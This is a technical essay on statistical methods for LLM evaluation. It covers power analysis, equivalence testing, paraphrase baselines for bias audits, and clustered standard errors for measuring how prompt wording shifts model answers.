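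An experiment can reliably detect only shifts larger than the smallest observed difference that counts as significant. If the true shift equals that threshold, the observed difference falls below it half the time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives 11 points as the minimum detectable difference between two models on a test of 164 coding problems when the comparison ignores that both models answered the same problems. That figure is 1.96 standard errors, so a true difference of 11 points would reach significance only about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be roughly 15 points.

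Ten samples of each phrasing can reliably detect only very large shifts. The formula gives 80% power for a shift of 53 points centred on 50%, but it relies on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation with so few samples. An exact calculation over all possible counts shows that Boschloo's test reaches 80% power when the rates are 20% and 80%, a shift of 60 points. Fisher's test has only 64% power at those rates.

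### Why significant results from small experiments exaggerate

When power is low, significant results also tend to exaggerate the shift. Suppose the true rates are 60% and 80%, and the analyst draws ten samples of each phrasing. With Boschloo's test, the observed difference must be at least 40 points to be significant, which is double the true shift of 20 points. The result is significant about 13% of the time, and the observed difference then averages 52 points. With 50 samples of each phrasing, significant differences average about 26 points, much closer to the true shift.

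van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the exaggeration always grows as power falls, provided the estimate follows a bell curve around the true value. Their result also lets an analyst calculate its size. If the true shift is $\theta$ standard errors and the threshold is $c=1.96$, the average significant result exceeds the true shift by a factor of

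$$1+\frac{\phi(c-\theta)+\phi(c+\theta)-2\theta\,[1-\Phi(c+\theta)]}{\theta\,[2-\Phi(c-\theta)-\Phi(c+\theta)]},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area to its left. At 13% power the factor is about 2.9, according to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020). That is close to the 2.6 in the ten-sample example, where the counts follow the curve only roughly.

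If the true rates are 50% and 55% and each phrasing gets 50 samples, the power is 8%. The shift measured in significant results then averages about 24 points, nearly five times the true shift, and about 9% of those results have the wrong sign. Their confidence intervals are unreliable too. Van Zwet and Cator also prove that when power is 50% or lower, 95% intervals from significant results cover the true value less than 95% of the time. In this example they cover it about 60% of the time. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a more extreme calculation by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, in which significant results from a study with 6% power exaggerated the effect 9.7-fold and had the wrong sign 24% of the time.

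Small samples also have low power and exaggerate significant differences when each of many questions gets one answer per condition. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) simulated McNemar's test on 500 questions, assuming that two models differ by 2 points in accuracy and that exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions. The power was about 25%, and significant results exaggerated the difference by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 questions, the power rose to nearly 80% and the factor fell to 1.1. The same calculation applies to one model with two prompt templates.

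A literature that publishes mainly significant wording effects will therefore overstate them, even if every analysis is correct.

### Three or more answers

With more than two possible answers, the analyst needs one number for the size of the whole shift. The usual choice is Cohen's $w$, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. For two phrasings with equal numbers of samples and answer probabilities $p_k$ and $q_k$,

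$$w^2=\sum_k\frac{(p_k-q_k)^2}{2(p_k+q_k)}.$$

When a shift exists, Pearson's statistic approximately follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, whose mean is higher than the ordinary chi-square's by $\lambda=2nw^2$. Power is the share of this distribution above the test's usual cutoff. For 80% power at the 5% level, $\lambda$ must be 7.85 with two possible answers, 9.63 with three, 10.90 with four and 15.65 with ten. The number of samples per phrasing is then $n=\lambda/(2w^2)$.

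Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time, answers "no" 30% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, and a rewording changes these rates to 50%, 30% and 20%. Then

$$w^2=\frac{0.1^2}{2(1.1)}+0+\frac{0.1^2}{2(0.3)}=0.0212,$$

so $w$ is 0.146 and the analyst needs about 228 samples per phrasing. Most of $w^2$ comes from the refusals, because a 10-point change is more conspicuous in a rare answer. If the analyst had recorded only whether each reply was "yes", the experiment would have needed 385 samples per phrasing. A test of refusals alone would have needed 197, but only an analyst who expected refusals to change would have planned it.

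For a fixed $w$, going from two possible answers to ten doubles the required sample. (For 60% against 80%, this method gives 83 samples instead of 79, because Pearson's test calculates its standard error from the pooled rate.)

### Finding power by simulation

Many of the tests for free text have no power formula, and the chi-square approximation fails when most answers are rare. In those cases the analyst can simulate the experiment. Card and colleagues describe the procedure for language research, and Wickelmaier (2021), in *Simulating the Power of Statistical Tests*, gives short programs for many standard tests. For two phrasings, the analyst

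1. writes down an assumed answer distribution for each phrasing, including the shift to detect;
2. draws $n$ random answers from each distribution;
3. runs exactly the test planned for the real data and records the p-value, the size of the observed shift and its direction;
4. repeats the draw and the test several thousand times, and takes the share of significant results in the right direction as the power;
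5. raises or lowers $n$ until the power reaches the target.

With 5,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a simulation error of about half a percentage point. The recorded shifts also show how much the significant results overestimate the true shift. If a script or a judge will classify the replies, the simulation should include the kinds of mistake they make, at realistic rates, because scoring errors usually reduce power.

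Free text has no simple distribution to draw from, but the analyst can estimate power by collecting a few hundred real replies and resampling from them. It is safer to draw both batches from one collection and then add a known shift, for example by replacing 20% of one batch with replies that recommend something else. Drawing one batch from A's replies and the other from B's will overstate the power, because two finite collections always differ somewhat, even if the phrasings cause no shift.

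Simulation can also show that a test has low power because of the measure it uses. Yang and colleagues simulated edits that changed a model's answer probabilities by known amounts. At moderate effect sizes, tests based on the flip rate detected the changes little more often than their false-positive rate of 5%, whereas tests based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities had high power. If the flip rate compares only the more likely answer under each phrasing, it misses a change from 95% to 85% "yes" because "yes" is still more likely. The divergence's advantage depends on having the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

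### When the number of possible answers is very large

Computer scientists have studied how the required sample grows with the number of possible answers in work on closeness testing, the problem of deciding whether two unknown distributions are identical or at least a stated distance apart. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues found the best possible growth rate for tests that are right at least two-thirds of the time (*Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, 2013). For fairly large shifts, the sample grows in proportion to the number of possible answers raised to the power 2/3. For very small shifts, it grows in proportion to the square root of that number divided by the square of the shift. With 1,000 times as many possible answers, a large shift therefore takes about 100 times as many samples to detect in the worst case.

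This is much cheaper than learning both distributions accurately, where the sample has to grow in direct proportion to the number of possible answers. Chan and colleagues use a simple statistic. If an answer occurs $X$ times under one phrasing and $Y$ times under the other, it contributes

$$\frac{(X-Y)^2-X-Y}{X+Y}.$$

An answer that occurs only once contributes zero, so 100 different answers in 100 samples give a total of zero, as they should. With batches of equal size, the total is Pearson's statistic minus the number of different answers observed. Shuffling the phrasing labels doesn't change the number of different answers, so a permutation test gives the same p-value with either statistic.

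Allowing one error in three is far too lax for most purposes. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound on how many samples stricter limits require. By that bound, reducing both kinds of error from one in three to one in 20 increases the required sample by only about 40% when the shift is large and there are many possible answers.

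Like the bounds on estimating distances, these bounds omit constant factors and describe the pairs of distributions that are hardest to tell apart. A model that gives one of the same five answers 95% of the time is easier to test than one that spreads its answers over thousands, and simulation can account for this.

### Choosing a realistic shift

All these calculations require the size of the shift, which nobody knows yet. I would choose a size based on the decision that the result will inform. Suppose a company would reject a reworded instruction if it raised the refusal rate from 5% to 10%, but would accept a smaller increase. It then needs 432 samples of each wording. If two models are 3 points apart on a benchmark, a wording effect of 3 points could reverse their order, and an experiment that can detect only 10-point effects can't rule that out. Wickelmaier recommends planning for the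 smallest effect that the researcher would regret missing, even if the researcher expects a larger one.

Published shifts can show whether the plan is realistic. Card and colleagues estimate typical improvements from past results on a benchmark, but Wickelmaier advises never taking an effect size from another study, because selection for significance has probably inflated it. This warning applies less to studies that report every comparison. In one run, *Testing for LLM response differences* sampled 20 wordings of its question about Fisher 50 times each and estimated "yes" rates from about 90% to 100%. Some of that range is sampling noise, so most pairs of these wordings probably differ by only a few percentage points. Fifty samples per wording would rarely detect such a shift.

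An analyst can't use a flip rate as the shift in the formula. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of words and word pieces changed by a paraphrase from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one medical triage question rose from 6% to 14%. This suggests that heavier rewording has larger effects, but it doesn't show how large the shift was. A flip rate does help in planning a McNemar test, where it measures the noise. On 919 exam questions, Yang and colleagues' paraphrases changed 14.1% of results from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At that rate, a test on 919 questions has 80% power to detect an average shift of about 3.5 points.

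A pilot helps estimate the base rate, the share of replies that the script can't read and the variety of answers, but it is a poor guide to the size of the shift. If the true rates are 60% and 80%, a pilot with 20 samples of each phrasing could easily show a difference of 5 points or of 35. The rule of 4 divided by the squared shift would give 1,600 samples per phrasing in the first case and about 33 in the second. Pilots that reach significance are the most misleading. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* describes how researchers base a follow-up on an inflated estimate, use too small a sample, and then conclude that the first result failed to replicate. For example, an analyst who sees 30 against 40 "yes" answers might plan a repeat with 79 samples of each phrasing. If the true rates are 65% and 75%, the repeat has only 28% power.

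### Power calculated from the observed shift

Some analysts calculate power after the experiment by putting the observed rates into the formula. For 30 against 40 this gives 61%, the same number as before, but it now relies on treating the observed rates as the true rates. The earlier 61% is the power if the true rates are 60% and 80%, whatever the samples turn out to be. The confidence interval for the shift runs from 2.5 to 37.5 points, and the power would be about 6% if the true shift were at the low end and 99% if it were at the high end.

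As Card and colleagues point out, power calculated from the observed effect adds no information beyond the p-value. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%, and a non-significant result always has less, so low observed power doesn't explain why a result was non-significant. An analyst can still legitimately calculate power after the experiment for a shift chosen on other grounds, such as the 5-point rise in refusals that would have changed the company's decision.

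## When exact equality is the wrong hypothesis

With enough samples, a test of exact equality will detect a shift for almost any rewording. In the RA Fisher experiment from *Testing for LLM response differences*, each wording received 168,700 answers, and the "yes" rates of 87.0% and 94.8% were about 80 standard errors apart. An experiment of this size would usually detect a shift of a third of a percentage point.

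The paper is inconsistent about whether the second question differed only in the dots of "R.A." or also ended in "a great man", and the ending may matter more than the dots. In a later experiment, all the reference wordings asked whether Fisher was "a great man", some with dots and some without. In one run, their estimated "yes" rates ranged from about 90% to 100%, a range that includes 94.8% but not 87.0%.

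A user can't tell from a tiny p-value whether a 7.8-point shift matters, whatever caused it. Instead of testing for exact equality, the analyst can use an equivalence test to check whether the shift is smaller than a size fixed in advance, or compare it with a baseline of harmless rewordings to check whether it is larger than ordinary rephrasing would produce.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence margin is the largest shift that the analyst declares, in advance, too small to matter. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the true shift is at least as large as the margin, so the data have to rule out an important shift. The usual method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. With a margin of $m$, the analyst

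1. tests whether the data rule out a true shift of $-m$ or lower;
2. tests whether the data rule out a true shift of $+m$ or higher;
3. claims equivalence only if both tests are significant at the 5% level.

A false positive is now a claim of equivalence when the true shift is at least as large as the margin. Running two tests doesn't raise the false positive rate above 5%, because the true shift can't be both below $-m$ and above $+m$. A false claim therefore always requires one particular test to wrongly reject its null hypothesis.

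The analyst can get the same answer by checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. The level is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests leaves 5% beyond one end of the interval.

For 30 against 40 "yes" answers, the 90% interval for the difference is 0.20 ± 1.645 × 0.089, or about 0.05 to 0.35. With a 10-point margin, the phrasings fail the equivalence test, but the interval includes shifts of 5 to 10 points, so the data don't show that the shift exceeds the margin. The wording probably has an effect, but 50 samples per phrasing are too few to tell whether it is large enough to matter.

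In the Fisher experiment, the 90% interval for the shift runs from about 7.6 to 8.0 points. Although the shift is clearly real, the two questions are equivalent at a 10-point margin, but not at a 5-point margin.

The interval can be too narrow when nearly all the answers are the same. If both phrasings get 50 "yes" answers out of 50, the interval has zero width, as does the bootstrap interval, and would establish equivalence at any margin. Combining the two phrasings' Wilson intervals instead gives a range of about −5 to +5 points.

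### Sample sizes for equivalence

Equal counts are not enough to show equivalence. If each phrasing had produced 35 "yes" answers out of 50, the 90% interval for the difference would still run from −15 to +15 percentage points.

Suppose the true shift is zero and both "yes" rates are $p$. To claim equivalence, the observed difference must stay at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin on both sides. For 80% power, it can fail to do so 10% of the time on each side, which corresponds to 1.28 standard errors. The margin must therefore equal 1.645 + 1.28 standard errors, which gives

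$$n=(1.645+1.28)^2\,\frac{2p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

If the true shift is small but not zero, only the nearer limit of the margin matters, so 0.84 replaces 1.28 and the distance from the true shift to that limit replaces $m$. The table assumes "yes" rates centred on 70%.

| True shift in points | Margin in points | Samples per phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 360 |
| 5 | 10 | about 1,040 |
| 0 | 5 | about 1,440 |
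| 2 | 5 | about 2,880 |
| 0 | 2 | about 9,000 |

Detecting a shift from 65% to 75% takes 326 samples. Ruling out a 10-point shift takes only slightly more if the true shift is zero, but the required sample grows quickly as the true shift approaches 10 points, so an analyst who expects a small, harmless shift should plan for it.

The same calculation works for many questions with one answer each under two conditions, if the share of questions whose result changes replaces $2p(1-p)$. Singh gives tables for this design but calculates them with 0.84 while assuming a true difference of zero. That allows a 20% chance of failure on each side, so the real power is about 60%, not the stated 80%. For two compressed models that disagreed on 17.7% of mathematics problems, Singh calculates that a 2-point margin requires 2,730 problems, but 80% power would require about 3,780.

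### Several possible answers

With three or more answers, the analyst can set the margin on the total variation distance. This distance equals the largest difference in probability that any group of answers can show:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\max_S\,[P(S)-Q(S)],$$

where $S$ can be "taxi", "taxi or bus", or any other group. The analyst computes a one-sided upper limit for each group's difference and takes the largest:

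$$U=\max_S\left[\hat p(S)-\hat q(S)+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(S)(1-\hat p(S))+\hat q(S)(1-\hat q(S))}{n}}\right].$$

If $U$ is below the margin, the phrasings are equivalent. There is no need to correct for the number of groups, because the true distance is that of one particular group, whose own upper limit falls below it only about 5% of the time, and including more groups can only raise $U$. With two answers, the method reduces to the 90% interval, so 30 against 40 gives 0.35 again.

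In the airport example, where only the shares of "taxi" and "bus" answers changed, the observed distance is 0.20 and $U$ is about 0.33. Testing only the share of "train" answers would give an interval of −16 to +16 points for the change in that share.

The method is conservative when there are many possible answers, because noise inflates the observed distance. If a model chose among 20 answers with equal probability under both phrasings, showing equivalence within 10 points would take roughly 1,600 samples per phrasing. A yes/no question with a 50% "yes" rate would take about 430. If nearly all the free-text answers were different, $U$ would be close to 1 and the method could not show equivalence. Grouping the answers first would help, but the conclusion would then apply only to the groups.

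### Choosing and registering the margin

The margin should depend on the decision the result will inform. For the company that would not accept a rise in refusals from 5% to 10%, the margin is 5 points at most. A 10-point margin would allow refusals to triple, though it is tempting because it needs only about 80 samples per phrasing, compared with about 330 for a 5-point margin.

An analyst who chooses the margin after seeing the data can always find one that works. For 30 against 40, a margin of 35 points would work. The analyst should therefore record the margin, scoring rules, test and sample size beforehand in a dated document, preferably a public registration. This is rare. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had a numerical margin stated in advance.

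Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) set an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points in *NOLLI*, a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean. It compares languages rather than paraphrases, but the statistical problem is the same. They had adjusted the puzzles until a reference model solved about 75%, 50% or 25% of them, with a tolerance of 10 points, and they used that tolerance as the margin. A difference between languages of less than 10 points would therefore be smaller than the tolerance used to set the puzzles' difficulty.

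In a test of 12 models on 2,400 puzzles per language, English accuracy minus Korean accuracy ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points. All 12 models passed the equivalence test after a correction for multiple tests, but some differences were still detectable. On 900 matched pairs of puzzles, McNemar's test was significant for four models, with differences of at most 4.8 points. The four uncorrected p-values lie between 0.01 and 0.04, so they are weak evidence by themselves. The evidence is clearer on the full set, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 49.5% of the English puzzles and 44.5% of the Korean ones, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors. The 90% interval for this difference runs from about 2.6 to 7.4 points, which excludes zero but is well inside the equivalence margin.

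With a 5-point margin, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and one other model would have failed. A 10-point margin is also lenient for the weakest models. Solar-100B solved 14.7% of the English puzzles, so it could have lost two thirds of its accuracy in Korean without exceeding the margin. Choi and colleagues excluded three models with overall accuracy below 3%. This was sensible because a model that solves almost nothing in either language would pass automatically.

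The result of an equivalence test can depend on the margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) used human ratings to compare eight models with similar scores. All 28 pairs were equivalent at a margin of 5 points, but only 24 were at 3 points. If a paper reports the 90% interval, readers can check equivalence at any margin. Bayesian models can directly estimate the probability that the shift is negligible, but they also need a margin.

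### A range of harmless rewordings

Sometimes nobody can say how large a difference in percentage points would matter, but it is easy to list rewordings that shouldn't matter. *Testing for LLM response differences* uses such a list to define a composite null hypothesis, which allows a set of values instead of one. Under this hypothesis, the new phrasing's "yes" rate lies within the range of rates that harmless rewordings produce.

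The analyst draws $r$ answers to each of $k$ harmless rewordings and $r$ answers to the new phrasing. If $\hat p_j$ is the "yes" rate for the $j$-th rewording and $\hat p'$ is the rate for the new phrasing, the test statistic is

$$T=\min_j|\hat p_j-\hat p'|.$$

The test reports a shift only if $T$ exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, meaning that the new phrasing is far from every rewording.

The result depends on the reference set. Suppose a new phrasing gets 80% "yes", the rewordings get 60%, 66% and 72%, and the threshold is 10 points. The smallest gap is 8 points, so the analyst reports no shift. Without the third rewording, the smallest gap would have been 14 points, and the analyst would have reported a shift. Adding rewordings can lower $T$ but never raise it, so a broader definition of "harmless" makes shifts harder to find. The analyst has to fix both the list and the margin before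 seeing any answers.

Using too few reference wordings causes false positives. The researchers assume that the harmless rates are spread evenly over an interval. If that interval is 20 points wide and the threshold is 5 points, a harmless phrasing at the edge of the interval has a 25% chance of being within 5 points of any one reference wording. With 11 reference wordings, the chance that none is that close is 0.75¹¹, or about 4%. This calculation treats the rates as known, but each rate has sampling noise. Adding reference wordings therefore also makes it more likely that one of their measured rates will be close to the new phrasing's rate by chance, which would hide a real shift.

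The researchers tried the test on the same small Llama model at a temperature of 1.9, much higher than usual. Their reference set varied Fisher's name and title, and alternated between "was a" and "worked as a" and between "statistician" and "biostatistician". The test mostly stopped reporting a shift when the only change was to write "R.A. Fisher". It still detected the change from "statistician" to "eugenicist", and with large budgets it also detected "geneticist".

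Those sample sizes are enormous for a single question. One version of the test used $k = 26$ reference wordings with $r = 192{,}307$ answers each. The researchers generated about 24 million answers in total, which cost only about $200 because the model is small. Even with this many answers, the paper's theorem does not guarantee the intended 10% false-positive rate for that version. The theorem's upper limit on the rate includes the term $2k/\sqrt r$, which is already 12% here. The researchers' simulations suggest that such limits are loose, so the actual rate may be much lower. They also found that the reference wordings' rates were not evenly spread, contrary to the assumption.

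A rank test needs far fewer answers. The analyst draws 50 answers to each of the original question, 19 harmless rewordings and the new phrasing, for 1,050 in total. If the new phrasing is just another harmless rewording, its rate has a 1 in 20 chance of being the farthest from the original's, or slightly more if ties count. The comparison is fair even with few answers per phrasing, because all 20 rates have the same kind of sampling noise. But with only three harmless rewordings, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.25.

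A non-significant result from either test doesn't show that a phrasing is harmless. A small experiment will rarely find that a new phrasing is outside the range, even when it is. A phrasing with a different meaning can also fall inside the range by coincidence, since very different questions can have the same "yes" rate.

### Paraphrases as a baseline for deliberate edits

Researchers who audit a model for bias need a similar baseline. They edit one detail, such as a patient's gender, and want to know whether answers change because of that detail or just because the text is slightly different. Yang and colleagues compare each deliberate edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of words and word pieces, since heavier rewording changes more answers.

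In their best-known comparison, a model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase (p = 0.27). This is not evidence of equivalence, because the 90% interval for the difference, calculated from the p-value, runs from roughly −1 to 3 points, so gender could account for up to 3 points of extra changes. A model with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase (p = 0.038).

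Yang and colleagues then repeated an analysis of MedPerturb, a set of clinical cases with altered versions. An earlier study had concluded that gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced doctors. Using 100 cases, Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests, one for each combination of three yes/no treatment questions, four kinds of edit, two Llama models and five measures of change. After correction for multiple tests, only five results were significant against the paraphrase baseline. All five involved the smaller model and an edit that added exclamations and expressive words. Neither swapping nor removing gender had a significant effect.

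The results for the style edits depended heavily on the baseline. When Yang and colleagues used a different baseline, adding one irrelevant sentence about a family member to each case, expressive language had significant effects on both models. That sentence changes far less text than the style edits do, so the comparison is biased towards finding an effect. The paraphrase baseline had a milder form of the same problem. For edits that changed more than 20% of the text, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target, and all the others changed too little. This bias makes the non-significant results for style more convincing and the five significant ones less so.

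A test against a paraphrase baseline can also reject equality when the effect on answers is small. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in 4,472 professional biographies from the Bias-in-Bios dataset and asked two Qwen models whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about 0.5, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰. But for the larger model, the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because the models usually gave one profession a very high probability. The sample was large enough to detect a small effect with near certainty, which was also the problem in the Fisher experiment. The reader still needs a margin to decide whether 0.7 points matter.

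Yang and colleagues also tested the MedPerturb edits against sampling noise alone, by drawing ten answers to each prompt. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeating the same prompt would. Twelve of those 14 were not significant against the paraphrase baseline. Paraphrasing doesn't necessarily explain all twelve because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the two tests use different data and different statistics. The sampling-noise test requires only some difference between the answers to the original and edited prompts, while the paraphrase test requires the edit to have a larger average effect than the paraphrase, which is harder to show with 100 cases.

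### When the baseline is itself a defect

A paraphrase baseline treats sensitivity to rewording as background variation, but that sensitivity may be the most serious problem. If harmless rewordings move a model's "yes" rate between 60% and 90%, a new phrasing at 85% passes the composite test, but the 30-point range is still a good reason not to rely on the model's answer. A medical model that changes 14% of its exam answers after someone rewrites one sentence is unreliable, whether or not gender adds to the effect.

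Choosing a model by counting significant biases can also favour the worse one, because the more a model's answers vary at baseline, the larger an effect must be to reach significance. In the comparison on exam questions, a gender swap changed 14.9% of the smaller model's answers and 7.4% of the larger one's. Yet only the larger model showed a significant effect of gender, because paraphrases rarely changed its answers. Sampling noise causes the same problem. On one MedPerturb question, a gender swap moved the two models' answers by nearly the same amount, but the result was significant only for the larger model, whose repeated answers varied less.

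Poor paraphrases add to this problem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a clinical case can alter its emphasis or make the patient sound less reliable. Such a paraphrase may change the answers for good reasons, and a real bias then has to be larger to be detected.

Like the flip rate, a comparison of only the size of the changes ignores their direction. A paraphrase that raises the chance of "yes" by 10 points on half the questions and lowers it by 10 on the other half would look the same as a change of race that raises it by 10 on all of them.

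This may have happened in the re-analysis of DiscrimEval, a benchmark of decisions such as whether to approve a loan. In the larger Llama model, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 over 70 scenarios, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. None of the 14 demographic changes differed significantly from the paraphrase baseline. But the five measures in those tests don't distinguish increases in the probability of "yes" from decreases, so the result doesn't show that paraphrases also favour one answer. A better test would compare the average signed change after each edit, as Yang and colleagues did for the biographies.

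An audit can avoid most of these losses by separately reporting how often answers change when the question is repeated, paraphrased or deliberately edited, and by setting an absolute margin on the directional effect. If a hospital decides that treatment rates for otherwise identical men and women may differ by at most 2 percentage points, that limit applies however strongly the model reacts to a paraphrase.

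## Error bars when questions, phrasings and samples are all drawn

If a claim concerns only phrasings A and B, separate calls give independent samples and the earlier tests apply. To support a claim about phrasings in general, the analyst must sample in two stages, first drawing phrasings and then drawing several samples of each. Samples of the same phrasing share the effect of its wording, so they resemble each other more than samples of different phrasings do. A group of samples that share a phrasing or a question is called a cluster, and the samples within it are not independent.

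Suppose the chance of "yes" varies across phrasings around a mean $\mu$, with variance $\tau^2$. The intra-cluster correlation is the share of the total variance in answers that lies between clusters, here $\rho=\tau^2/[\mu(1-\mu)]$. With $k$ phrasings and $r$ samples of each, the variance of the overall "yes" rate is

$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{kr}\,\big[1+(r-1)\rho\big].$$

The term in square brackets is the design effect. For 20 phrasings with 50 samples each and $\rho=0.1$, it is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 169 independent ones. If the mean "yes" rate is 70%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, while the ordinary formula gives 1.4.

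A correlation of 0.1 means that "yes" rates vary across phrasings with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the correlation would be about 0.012, but the design effect with 50 samples per phrasing would still be 1.6.

Qiu checked such predictions on real test results in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026). GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. For a small open model, the correlation between variants of a template was about 0.74. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten. Ordinary 95% intervals had about the same width in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

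The design effect predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.8, but on held-out questions it grew by a factor of 3.5. Qiu attributes the gap to the 100-template tests, which were unusually precise because they used much of the available pool of templates. A formula that accounts for this predicted a factor of 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52.

Correlations vary too much from task to task for an analyst to assume a standard value. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found a typical correlation of under 0.04 between tasks from the same project. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 from repeated runs of a code benchmark.

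The analyst also has to say which phrasings the sample represents. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format and scoring. Even then, if a model wrote all the paraphrases, the error bars apply to other paraphrases that model would write, which may differ from real users' wordings.

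### Clustered standard errors

An analyst can calculate a standard error for clustered data without estimating $\rho$. Miller recommends a formula that social scientists use. For $n$ scores with overall mean $\bar s$, where $s_{i,c}$ is the $i$-th score in cluster $c$, it is essentially

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds up the deviations from the mean within one cluster. If the scores in a cluster are unrelated, positive and negative deviations mostly cancel. If they tend to be high or low together, the deviations accumulate and the standard error grows. Miller compared this with the ordinary standard error on results from Anthropic's models:

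| Benchmark | What forms a cluster | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | One mathematics question in ten languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |

MGSM is the closest of these to a set of paraphrases. Squaring its ratio gives a design effect of 3.5, so its 2,500 answers give about as much information as 700 independent ones.

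To compare two prompt templates on the same questions, the analyst applies the formula to the differences. If $d_{i,c}$ is the score on a question under one template minus its score under the other, Miller's paired version is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired, clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i}(d_{i,c}-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

As in McNemar's test, comparing the two templates question by question removes the difficulty that a question has under both. Clustering then matters only if questions in the same cluster tend to shift together. When each question has several samples, the analyst should average them first and enter one difference per question. Miller warns that treating all the samples as separate observations gives a wrong standard error, because answers to the same question are not independent.

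### Nested and crossed designs

In a nested design, each question has its own paraphrases. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break European law, has 600 requests derived from 60 originals. The researchers ran each request ten times, averaged the ten scores and clustered on the 60 originals. Clustering on the original request accounts for any similarity among its variants and among repeated runs, so the variants need no separate adjustment.

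In a crossed design, every template is applied to every question, so each answer belongs to two overlapping clusters, one for its question and one for its template. Suppose an analyst applies five polite and five blunt templates to the same questions, and accuracy varies between templates of the same style with a standard deviation of 3 points. The choice of templates alone gives the difference in accuracy between styles a standard error of 3 × √(2/5), or 1.9 points, regardless of the number of questions. Clustering only on questions would miss this source of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about model judges, whose individual preferences add an error that more test items cannot reduce.

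The usual solution is to cluster by both question and template. The analyst adds the variance clustered by question to the variance clustered by template, then subtracts the variance clustered by each combination of question and template, which the first two both include. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) clusters by survey question and by the person's profile in a study where a model answered up to 116 survey questions in the role of each of 2,700 people. The study's main conclusions did not change with this clustering.

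The choice of cluster depends on how the analyst drew the data and what the claim covers:

| Data | Claim | Cluster on |
|---|---|---|
| Two phrasings of one question, many samples each | These two phrasings differ | Nothing |
| Many phrasings of one question, many samples each | Phrasings of this question in general | Phrasing |
| Many questions, each with its own paraphrases | Questions of this kind | Question |
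| Two templates applied to many questions | These two templates, on questions of this kind | Question |
| Several templates of each style applied to many questions | The two styles, on questions of this kind | Question and template |

If several questions share a passage, the passage replaces the question in the last column.

One answer per combination of question and template is enough to compute these standard errors, but not to separate the effect of wording from sampling noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs per combination for this reason. *Brittlebench* (2026), which applies several rewordings to each test item, treats its estimate of the variance due to prompts as an upper limit.

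### The Rao–Scott correction

Pearson's chi-square test also assumes independent samples. The statisticians J. N. K. Rao and Alastair Scott proposed dividing its statistic by the design effect. Suppose an analyst writes ten formal and ten casual phrasings of a question and draws 50 samples of each. The formal phrasings get 325 "yes" answers out of 500 and the casual ones get 360. Pearson's statistic is 5.68, which would give a p-value of 0.017. If the design effect is 5.9, the corrected statistic is 0.96 and the p-value is 0.33.

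The analyst can estimate the design effect by squaring the ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one. With three or more possible answers, each may have its own design effect, because wording might affect refusals more than the balance of "yes" and "no". The simple correction divides the test statistic by an average design effect, and a more accurate version also reduces the degrees of freedom when the design effects are unequal.

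### Too few clusters

Clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters. The formula measures deviations from the observed mean, which is closer to the observed clusters than the true mean is. With five equal clusters, the squared standard error averages 4/5 of the true variance, which corresponds to a standard error about 11% too small. The estimated standard error is also noisy, and an interval of 1.96 standard errors does not allow for that. If the cluster averages are normally distributed, a test at the nominal 5% level has a false-positive rate of about 15% with five clusters, 7% with 20 and 6% with 50.

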